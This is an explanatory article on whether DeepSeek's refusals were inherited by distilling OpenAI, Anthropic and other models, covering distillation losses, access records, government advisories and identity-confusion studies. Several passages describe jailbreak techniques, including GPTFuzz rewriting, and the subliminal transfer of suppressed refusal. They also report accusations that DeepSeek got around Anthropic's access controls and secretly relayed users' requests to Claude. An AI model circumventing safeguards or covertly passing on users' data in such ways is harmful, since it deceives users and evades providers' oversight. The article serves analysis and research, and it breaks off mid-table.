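# Did DeepSeek's safety behaviour come from Western models? Distillation, refusals and the developer's intent

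## How one model learns from another's answers

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, which are programs that read a piece of text (the prompt) and write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its competitors include two American developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. All of these companies' models refuse some requests, and will usually decline to help a user make a nerve agent, for example. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or because it was trained on another model's answers and learned that model's refusals. The second explanation is possible for DeepSeek. According to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

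Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Developers routinely use distillation, most often to make a small, cheap model perform like a large one. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models with its outputs, according to Axios.

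### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a chain of thought, its step-by-step working, before its answer. DeepSeek (2025) credited large-scale reinforcement learning for R1's performance; in this kind of training a model tries out answers and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Alongside R1 the company published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1, and it changed its licence so that anyone may distil from R1's outputs. The main releases since V3, with the dates in DeepSeek's own list, are these:

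| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 |
| 25 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 (preview) |
| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro (general release) |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 |

The current model is the October update, which DeepSeek advertised as faster and less wordy than the September version, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send every request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready, so a researcher who called "V4-Pro" through DeepSeek's own interface in October was testing V4.1-Flash.

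### The distillation loss

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the classical form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\ell(c) = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log p_\theta(a \mid c)$$

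where *c* is the text so far, *a* runs over all possible next tokens, *q* is the teacher's probability, *p* is the student's, and θ stands for the student's parameters.

A student can also learn from the teacher's text alone. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for machine translation: run the teacher over a set of inputs, keep what it writes, and train the student on those outputs as if they were the correct answers. The loss then shrinks, as *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) sets out, to the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's output. For a chatbot and a set of *N* prompts, that is

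$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\; y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *y*ᵢ,ₜ is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer to it, and *T*ᵢ is the length of that answer. The inner sum adds up −log *p* over the tokens in the teacher's answer, and the outer one averages over the prompts. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if the student gives it a probability of 0.05. This is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Here the teacher writes those answers instead of a human.

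Suppose the set includes the nerve-agent request, and the teacher wrote "I can't help with that". A student that would have begun with "First" has a high loss on the token "I", and training pushes it towards the refusal. The formula doesn't mark those tokens as safety behaviour, so the student learns them the same way it learns the steps of a proof.

Suppose the set holds a million algebra problems and no harmful requests. The outer sum runs only over the prompts in the set, so no term depends on how the student replies to a question about nerve agents. Such data does not directly teach refusal, however cautious the teacher is. This matters for DeepSeek because a developer who wants to copy a rival model's skill in mathematics or programming has little reason to send that model dangerous questions. The refusals would cost money without teaching either skill, and a developer who received some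 by accident might well delete them.

The word "directly" matters because every prompt shares the same parameters, so training on algebra can change what the model does elsewhere. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal inside a teacher model, collected its answers to harmless prompts only, and trained students on them. In the worst case, the student gave unsafe answers to 60 of 100 harmful test prompts, compared with 6 for a control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers. This is hidden transfer (first described as "subliminal learning"), in which a trait of the teacher reaches the student through data that has no visible connection with it. It is an exception to the reading of the formula above, though perhaps a narrow one for DeepSeek. Teacher and student came from the same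 model family, and König and colleagues caution that the effect may fail between different architectures. The trait that transferred was also a loss of refusal, in students that already refused harmful requests.

### Why the student usually gets only text

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers. The customer sends a prompt through an app or a programming interface (an API) and receives finished text. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of a few of the likeliest tokens, but returning the full set would mean sending something like a hundred thousand numbers for every token of the reply, and it would give a competitor much better teaching material. Song and Zheng explain that full probabilities are better because they also score the alternatives the teacher didn't choose. If the teacher refuses a borderline request 70% of the time, the probabilities show that split at once,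 while a single answer is either a refusal or a reply. With enough repeated answers to the same prompt, the text loss averages out to the classical one, so a customer with only text can approach the same target at greater expense. Matching probabilities token by token also requires a shared vocabulary of tokens, which models from different companies seldom have. If DeepSeek did distil from OpenAI or Anthropic, it therefore most likely worked from text.

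In off-policy distillation, the student learns by copying text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores or corrects the result. Song and Zheng use mathematics to illustrate a known weakness of off-policy distillation. Once the student makes a wrong step of its own, the teacher's solution no longer shows how to continue. Copied refusals should have the same weakness. A student that has seen only refusals that begin at the first word has no example of how to stop after it has started to comply. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse, often work by getting the model to start complying.

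### Three routes from a Western model to DeepSeek's

Most people who say that DeepSeek distilled ChatGPT mean that it used a Western model's answers as training examples. This requires an account with the provider, or the use of someone else's, and a large number of queries. The student model tends to pick up the wording of the answers as well as their content. If the prompts included harmful requests, it would pick up the teacher's refusals more or less word for word.

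A Western model could instead have served as a reward model, which grades replies. DeepSeek's model would write several replies to a prompt, the Western model would score them, and reinforcement learning would make the high-scoring replies more likely. Text-only access is enough, since the Western model can write its scores as text. Song and Zheng describe variants in which the trainer compares teacher and student responses, derives a list of criteria for each prompt, and rewards the student for meeting them. Grades could teach the student which requests to refuse without teaching it the teacher's phrasing, so similarity in wording is poor evidence of whether DeepSeek used this method. The prompts would still have to include harmful requests, because algebra problems, for example, would produce no refusals to reward.

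A model can also learn from another's answers through web contamination. People have posted ChatGPT's replies on the public internet since late 2022, and a developer that gathers trillions of tokens from the web will collect some of them without intending to and without needing an account. This is one reason why a DeepSeek model that introduces itself as ChatGPT does not prove that DeepSeek deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers. The posted replies include refusals, but these are a tiny part of a body of text as large as V3's, and the developer has not paired them with the requests it cares about.

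The line between deliberate copying and contamination is not always clear. For example, a developer might download a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and fine-tune on it, deliberately using the answers as training examples without leaving a trace in OpenAI's records.

### Refusals that have different sources

In a harm refusal, a model declines a request because the answer could help someone do serious harm. Developers usually train this behaviour into a model after it has learned general language skills. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, so DeepSeek's harm refusals could have come from either company's models. In a political refusal, a model declines or deflects a question because the Chinese state treats the subject as sensitive, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. ChatGPT and Claude answer such questions, so DeepSeek's models probably did not learn political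 refusals from them. DeepSeek's own training is the more plausible source, perhaps with help from the Chinese text in its data. A single refusal rate that combines both kinds is therefore of little use for tracing where either came from.

Some refusals come from a separate filter that a hosted service runs on inputs and outputs, rather than from the model itself. In November, DeepSeek began offering its app's safety checks to outside developers as an add-on that returns a refusal signal when it detects a risk (DeepSeek, 2026). Apps open to the public must switch it on. When DeepSeek publishes open weights, the model file that anyone can download and run, the release does not include these filters. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek acknowledges this in its risk policy of 3 December 2026 and will test every model intended for open release without the service's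 guardrails. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the same four areas.

Testing the weights is a better way to find out whether DeepSeek's model inherited behaviour from another model than testing the app. A refusal in the app could come from its filter, which can show what DeepSeek wants but not what the model learned from other models. Outside researchers can run this test on a recent model because the weights of V4.1-Flash are free to download under a permissive licence (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

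### What an inheritance claim needs

The claim that DeepSeek's models got their harm refusals from a Western model has four parts: DeepSeek obtained the Western model's outputs, it used them in training, the outputs carried safety behaviour, and that behaviour survived DeepSeek's later training. For copied text, carrying safety behaviour mainly means including refusals of harmful requests.

The claim is only as probable as all four together:

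$$P(\text{inherited}) = P(\text{obtained}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{obtained}) \times P(\text{carried} \mid \text{used}) \times P(\text{survived} \mid \text{carried})$$

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier claims are true. If someone were 90% sure of each of the first two claims and gave each of the last two even odds, the product would be about 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why proof that DeepSeek queried ChatGPT on a large scale would leave most of the question open. Web contamination makes the first two claims close to certain for any developer that trains on recent web text, so nearly all the doubt is about whether sparse refusals could teach a model anything lasting.

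Whether copied refusals survived is a separate question for each model in the table. R1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning, where rewards for correct mathematics could weaken those refusals and rewards for safe replies could replace them with DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash has a new architecture and new pretraining methods, so it is unlikely to be V3 with more training. Anything V3 had copied would have to reach V4.1-Flash another way, for instance if DeepSeek reused the old training data or used its older models as teachers.

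The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports the claim that DeepSeek's refusals were inherited. It is the probability of the observation if they were inherited, divided by its probability if they were not. A DeepSeek model's refusal to explain nerve agents has a ratio close to 1, because a company that wrote its own safety data would get the same result. A refusal that recited a rule peculiar to OpenAI would have a much higher ratio, although web contamination could produce that too.

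## Access records and official accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic have records that bear on the first part of the inheritance claim, that DeepSeek obtained a Western model's outputs. A company that runs a hosted model can see how a customer paid, what the customer asked and what the model answered. These records could therefore come close to proving that DeepSeek collected a rival's text, and could show whether that text included refusals. They cannot show whether DeepSeek then trained on the text, because any training took place on DeepSeek's own computers. The public has only the accusers' descriptions of the records and cannot check the counts in them.

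In the earlier illustration, even if records proved that DeepSeek had obtained and used Western models' outputs, the chance that its safety behaviour came from them would rise only from about 20% to 25%.

### OpenAI's blocked accounts and its memo to Congress

The earliest evidence dates from 2024. In January 2025, days after R1 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and blocked them on suspicion of distillation. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications of distillation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was more definite, saying that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train its own (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*).

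Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published a count of the queries or described the prompts. This evidence is limited, but it is the only specific evidence from before the release of V3 and R1.

OpenAI repeated the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and said it had detected new methods of getting past its defences. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, quote a more specific passage in which OpenAI wrote that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had developed ways around its access restrictions.

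If this is accurate, it rules out the most innocent explanation, that all the OpenAI text DeepSeek had came from ordinary web pages. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek used the text for training, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. An engineer in Hangzhou who only wanted help with a bug, or wanted to compare ChatGPT's scores with DeepSeek's, would also have to evade the restrictions. An outsider would need to know what prompts the accounts sent, and how often, to distinguish such uses from collecting training data.

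### What Anthropic counted

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for just under 1% of the total.

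Anthropic based the attribution on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It described groups of accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. It also said it had traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

Anthropic cites the pattern of the requests as evidence that they did not come from ordinary customers. One request for careful data analysis looks like normal work, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at one narrow skill, look like an effort to build a dataset. That inference is reasonable, though a company testing a rival's model at scale could also send repetitive prompts in bulk.

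Anthropic said DeepSeek sought three kinds of output from Claude. Some prompts had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning across a range of tasks, which would give DeepSeek chain-of-thought examples to train on. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. The rest had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

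That list does not include harm refusals. The reasoning prompts would have elicited refusals only if some of the tasks were dangerous, and Anthropic does not suggest that they were. The grading is harder to assess. A rubric for a chatbot's answers could well include "declines to help with weapons", in which case Claude's grades would have trained DeepSeek's model to refuse. Anthropic could see from its logs whether DeepSeek's rubrics had such an item, but it described the rubrics only in general terms.

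Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and in the same post it used the findings to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. But it had no obvious reason to understate DeepSeek's total, which was much smaller than MiniMax's.

### The American government's accusations

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department followed with a cable, described in TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies Anthropic had accused in February.

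The most detailed official document is a joint advisory, AA26-251A, that the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released on 8 September 2026. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote most about DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they described an organised campaign that had run since late 2024 and had contributed to the training of R1 and V3. They listed the American models that DeepSeek had used as teachers and the kinds of material it had taken, including legal work, chain-of-thought writing and the use of software tools. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds question answering and creative and occupational writing. Neither list includes safety behaviour.

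The agencies described the Chinese state's role cautiously, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness does not amount to direction, and SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state involvement.

How much the advisory adds to the companies' accusations depends on where the agencies got their information. Some of it probably came from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic described how MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and the advisory contains the same detail. Where the two accounts agree, both may be based on the same records. But the agencies also listed models from Google and from xAI, the maker of Grok. Anthropic could not have seen traffic to those models, so the agencies must have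 had other sources too.

### Which releases the named models could have fed

A student model can learn only from a teacher model that already exists, so SecureWorld's list of DeepSeek's alleged teachers, sorted here by release date, can be compared with DeepSeek's own releases.

| Alleged teacher | Released | Next DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| Several GPT-4 variants | From March 2023 | V3, for variants from before December 2024 |
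| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 14 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 |

CyberScoop counts twelve teacher models: four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of OpenAI's models and Grok 4. Eight of them, listed below the GPT-4 variants in the table, are newer than both the original V3 (December 2024) and the original R1 (January 2025), so they cannot have contributed to either. The other four are GPT-4 variants, and some of those may also be too new, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but GPT-4.1 only in April 2025.

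The agencies may have used "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek kept the V3 name until December 2025, and V3.1 or V3.2 could have learned from most of the listed models. A week or two between releases is too short to collect answers, train on them and test the result, so V3.1 is more likely than R1-0528 to have learned from Claude Sonnet 4, and V3.2-Exp is more likely than V3.1 to have learned from GPT-5. If the agencies did mean whole families, the advisory is consistent, but it has little to do with the original V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous.

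That weakens one of the agencies' sharper criticisms, that DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure describes a training run that ended in 2024, so it could not have included the cost of answers DeepSeek collected from Claude, Gemini, Grok or GPT-5 in 2025. The criticism can therefore rest only on data from the GPT-4 variants.

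If V3 or R1 inherited refusals from a teacher on SecureWorld's list, the teacher was an OpenAI model from 2024 or earlier. Evidence that DeepSeek queried Claude in 2025 is relevant to the later models. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, which would be a natural candidate for R1's teacher. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and it was the company's first model to reason at length before answering. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning of this kind.

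### Did DeepSeek pass its users' requests to Claude?

On 10 September 2026, two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a report on the misuse of its models in which it accused seven Chinese developers of distillation. It made a new kind of accusation against DeepSeek, saying the company had been sending some of its own customers' requests to Claude Opus without telling them, returning Claude's replies as if they came from a DeepSeek model, and collecting the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July 2026, about 80 times its February figure.

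The customers were using coding harnesses, programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode that let a model read files, run commands and work through programming tasks. Some harnesses work with models from several companies, and these customers had set theirs to use DeepSeek. Anthropic says DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text identifying the harness, tagged those users and relayed the requests of a selected group. It also says DeepSeek got around Anthropic's controls to obtain Claude's full reasoning, which customers would otherwise have seen only as a summary.

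Anthropic cited the contents of the relayed requests as evidence. An employee of a Chinese technology company asked for an analysis of internal documents about a flagship AI programme. Someone working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry exposed live passwords to a government database. Engineers were building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. These people probably would not have knowingly sent such material to an American company, which fits the claim that they believed they were using DeepSeek.

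The evidence still has gaps. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned about a sorting step inside DeepSeek's systems, though the requests may have included the tags. It also says some accounts it attributed to Alibaba had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several developers used the same resellers. When companies share accounts, knowing which account sent an exchange isn't enough to attribute it to one company. Anthropic says it attributed all these campaigns with high confidence.

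The only outside confirmation is signs that the Chinese authorities took the claim seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, who said China's internet regulator was investigating both companies over the routing of sensitive user data to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) covered the same investigation on 22 September and noted that Alibaba, whose alleged campaign was much larger, was not its focus. That makes sense if the regulator was concerned about Chinese data leaving the country rather than about distillation itself. Neither outlet reported a finding, and a regulator can open an investigation based on an accusation alone.

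If Anthropic's claim is true, some of the replies that customers received from "DeepSeek" in July 2026, including refusals, came from Claude. A researcher who tested DeepSeek's hosted service through one of these harnesses that month may have measured Claude's safety training. Tests that sent plain questions to the interface are less likely to be affected, because Anthropic describes relaying only for harness users. Tests of downloaded weights are not affected.

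The relayed requests would also have produced different training data, because they came from real customers rather than from a developer writing its own prompts. Among millions of coding requests, some will have sought help with malware or a break-in, and Claude would have refused some of those. This makes the relayed data the most likely of all the alleged collections to have contained harm refusals. DeepSeek could have filtered out the refusals before training, and it had a commercial reason to, because customers don't want a coding assistant that stops halfway through a job.

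Data collected in July 2026 cannot explain how V3, R1 or the V4 preview behaves, because DeepSeek had already released them. V4-Pro reached general release on 13 August, which left very little time to train on that data. V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, the day of Anthropic's report, is the first model the data could plausibly have shaped. Anthropic did not name a DeepSeek model that had learned from Claude, but it says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 with Claude's reasoning.

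### The replies

DeepSeek has not publicly responded in detail to the access records. None of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek has addressed a point relevant to the earlier accusation in its published account of its training data, where it says OpenAI-generated text in V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages.

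The Chinese government has replied several times. Its embassy in the United States called the White House's April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the accusations and called them an intentional attack on Chinese progress in AI, according to The Next Web. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) records that she had not read the specific reports.

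China's Commerce Ministry gave the fullest argument against the allegations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

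The ministry's two arguments are in tension, because calling the accusations groundless implies that there was no copying, while calling copying normal practice makes the dispute about whether DeepSeek had permission. Permission is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek's models inherited their safety behaviour, since refusals transfer equally well through a paid account or a fraudulent one. The agencies accept that distillation is a standard technique and object to its unauthorised use on a large scale. None of these government statements addresses the specific evidence, such as the accounts that Anthropic says it traced to DeepSeek researchers.

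### How much text is 150,000 exchanges?

Anthropic counted exchanges and not tokens, so any estimate of the amount of text needs an assumption about length. At 2,000 tokens each, which is generous for a chat reply and modest for a long chain of reasoning, the February count comes to

$$150{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 3 \times 10^{8}$$

or 300 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the share is

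$$\frac{3 \times 10^{8}}{1.48 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.00002$$

or about 0.002%. Lambert assumes longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, in his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table applies both assumptions to Anthropic's two counts for DeepSeek.

| Anthropic's count for DeepSeek | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Size relative to V3's pre-training data |
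|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (published February 2026) | 0.3 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.002% to 0.025% |
| 12.1 million (14 days of July 2026) | 24 billion | 121 to 303 billion | 0.16% to 2% |

If DeepSeek used the exchanges for supervised fine-tuning, their number should be compared with the size of a fine-tuning set, because fine-tuning comes after pre-training and needs far less data. DeepSeek describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples for R1, and the February count equals 19% of that. Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek collected the exchanges, so R1's set is useful only for judging scale, but a fifth of a fine-tuning set is enough to change how a model writes and reasons.

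The total matters even less for refusals. Suppose that 1% of the 150,000 exchanges were refusals of harmful requests, a high figure for a collection aimed at reasoning and grading. Those 1,500 examples would make up only 0.2% of a set of 800,000. But if nothing else in the set resembled a request for a nerve agent, they would be the model's only direct training on how to answer one. If DeepSeek had added 10,000 safety examples of its own, the copied ones would be 13% of the training on such requests, and DeepSeek's own policy would probably dominate wherever the two conflicted. The number of exchanges is therefore little help in judging inheritance unless one also knows how many were refusals and how many safety examples DeepSeek wrote itself.

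### Lambert's case that distillation matters less than claimed

Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote his analysis in response to Anthropic's February post. He accepts that Chinese developers distil from American models and thinks Anthropic's concern is fair, but he disagrees about how much they gain. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 samples barely enough for a serious experiment, and expects them to have had a negligible effect on V4 or whichever model they were for. He guesses that a small team ran the queries without much of the company knowing. He also doubts that Claude graded answers during a live reinforcement learning run, because DeepSeek had spread its access across so many accounts.

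He takes the other two developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. He estimates that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, and that this much data could noticeably improve a model. But he calls quantity a crude measure. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers makes a student model worse, and working out which ones help is itself a research problem.

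Lambert's other reason for doubt is reinforcement learning, which the best models now depend on. In this kind of training, the student model has to produce its own attempts, which takes most of the computing, and another model's text cannot replace them. Distillation can give a developer a better starting point, but the developer must still do the reinforcement learning itself. Lambert judges from the Chinese companies' published research that they do this very well.

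The July count weakens the part of his argument that rests on DeepSeek's small numbers. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, 12.1 million exchanges contain more tokens than the whole Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, and at the lengths he assumed, they approach the total he attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax together. The amount of distinct text is probably well below that, because a coding harness typically resends the whole conversation at each step, and a single programming task can produce dozens of exchanges that mostly repeat one another. DeepSeek may also have kept only some of what it relayed.

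Lambert was writing about capability. A student model needs a great many examples to become better at programming, but it may need comparatively few to learn to refuse a certain kind of request with an apology and a short explanation. A dataset that is negligible by his standard could therefore still affect how a model refuses. His point about reinforcement learning bears on whether that effect would last, because during that stage the model trains on its own answers and DeepSeek chooses which of them to reward.

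## Models that call themselves ChatGPT, and comparisons of writing style

OpenAI's and Anthropic's account records are private, but anyone can ask a DeepSeek model what it is. On 27 December 2024, the day after V3 came out, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported asking it eight times. V3 answered five times that it was ChatGPT and three times with its own name, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. The wording of the question affected the answer. Willison reports in *DeepSeek v3* that V3 replied that it was based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture when asked "what model are you?" and that it was DeepSeek-V3 when asked "what deepseek model are you?" TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* describes the same behaviour in DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, and its writer considered the answer sufficient proof.

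DeepSeek's recent models still call themselves ChatGPT. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that V4.1-Flash did so in 64% of conversations with no earlier messages, through DeepSeek's own interface. ZenMux, a company that routes requests to many developers' models, lists in its *Data Explorer* how often each model gives its correct name in ten languages. V4.1-Flash ranges from 0% in Japanese to 47% in Chinese, and the older V4-Pro from 77% in Japanese to 95% in Russian. The V4-Pro figures probably predate DeepSeek's redirection of V4-Pro requests, or come from another host. ZenMux reports only the rate of correct names, so some failures may be vague answers such as "an AI assistant" rather than a rival's name.

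### Where a model's name comes from

When a user asks a language model who it is, the model writes the name that is most probable given its training and the text so far, because it has no record of its maker to look up.

The system prompt, a block of instructions that an operator places before the user's first message, can by itself determine which model a chatbot claims to be. When Tian added a system prompt naming another model, every model substituted for that one claimed its name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, in ChatGPT's web interface, consistently corrected researchers who asked which version of Claude it was. Through the API with no system prompt, supposedly the same model gave confused answers.

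Without a system prompt, the name a model gives itself depends on its fine-tuning. Developers usually include examples that pair questions like "Who are you?" with the right answer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model with too few of these examples falls back on patterns from pre-training. Much of the web text in which an AI assistant introduces itself dates from after ChatGPT's launch and uses ChatGPT's name. Examples in one language may also have little effect in another, which could be why V4.1-Flash identifies itself most accurately in Chinese.

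The answer "I am ChatGPT" therefore suggests that ChatGPT's name was common in DeepSeek's training text and that DeepSeek did too little to override it. The answer does not show how that text got there, and DeepSeek says the text came from ordinary web pages. In *DeekSeek v3 the six million dollar model*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded from Beyer's count that DeepSeek had not effectively trained V3 on this question and that the answer was mostly a clue to its data sources.

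### Western models make the same mistake

When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro has said that it was Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. Li and colleagues list a case in which Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, also said that Baidu had developed it, and kept saying so when the user switched to English. Google had little reason to distil from Baidu, so these answers more likely came from Chinese web text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked which version of Claude it was, typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it, though the question was a leading one.

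Anthropic's models make this mistake too. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. V3's answer therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied OpenAI, because the same reasoning would show that Anthropic copied DeepSeek.

The same post reports that 36 of 102 models gave another model's name on at least one prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) found a somewhat lower rate, with 11 of 41 models naming the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. The models that named DeepSeek came from Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun and TNG Tech. TNG has built models from DeepSeek's open weights, so its model's wrong answer may reflect the model's actual origin. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial questioning, most false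 claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

When models misidentify their developer, they mostly name a famous one. Web contamination would produce this pattern, but so could distillation, because famous developers' models are the most attractive teachers. *Just Ask* attributes the pattern to famous developers' text dominating the data others use for fine-tuning.

### Attempts to measure identity confusion

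Li and colleagues tested 27 models, most of them Chinese and all older than V3, with 77 questions about identity. Where they could, they asked in a language other than the developer's own, because developers may have trained their models only on the obvious questions. Seven models (26%) misdescribed themselves, usually by naming the wrong creator. (The paper is careless with its counts and elsewhere gives six.)

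To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared each confused model's writing with that of the model it had named. They measured how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in answers to the same questions. Versions of the same model were very similar, while the confused models differed clearly from the ones they had named. They concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions, rather than signs of reuse.

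That result is good evidence against the accusation that a company just relabelled ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence against distillation. A model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers would still have its own pre-training and its own mix of nouns and verbs. Calling the name a hallucination also doesn't explain why a model produces "ChatGPT" rather than some other name.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to use such slips to measure distillation. Starting from 50 prompts, they used GPTFuzz, which repeatedly rewrites jailbreaks and keeps the ones that work, to get models to contradict the facts about their own origin. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The loose score is the share of attempts that produced any contradiction, and the strict score counts only answers in which the model claimed to be another known system. The hard score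 also excludes prompts containing identity-related words, which could have suggested the answer.

| Score | V3 | R1 |
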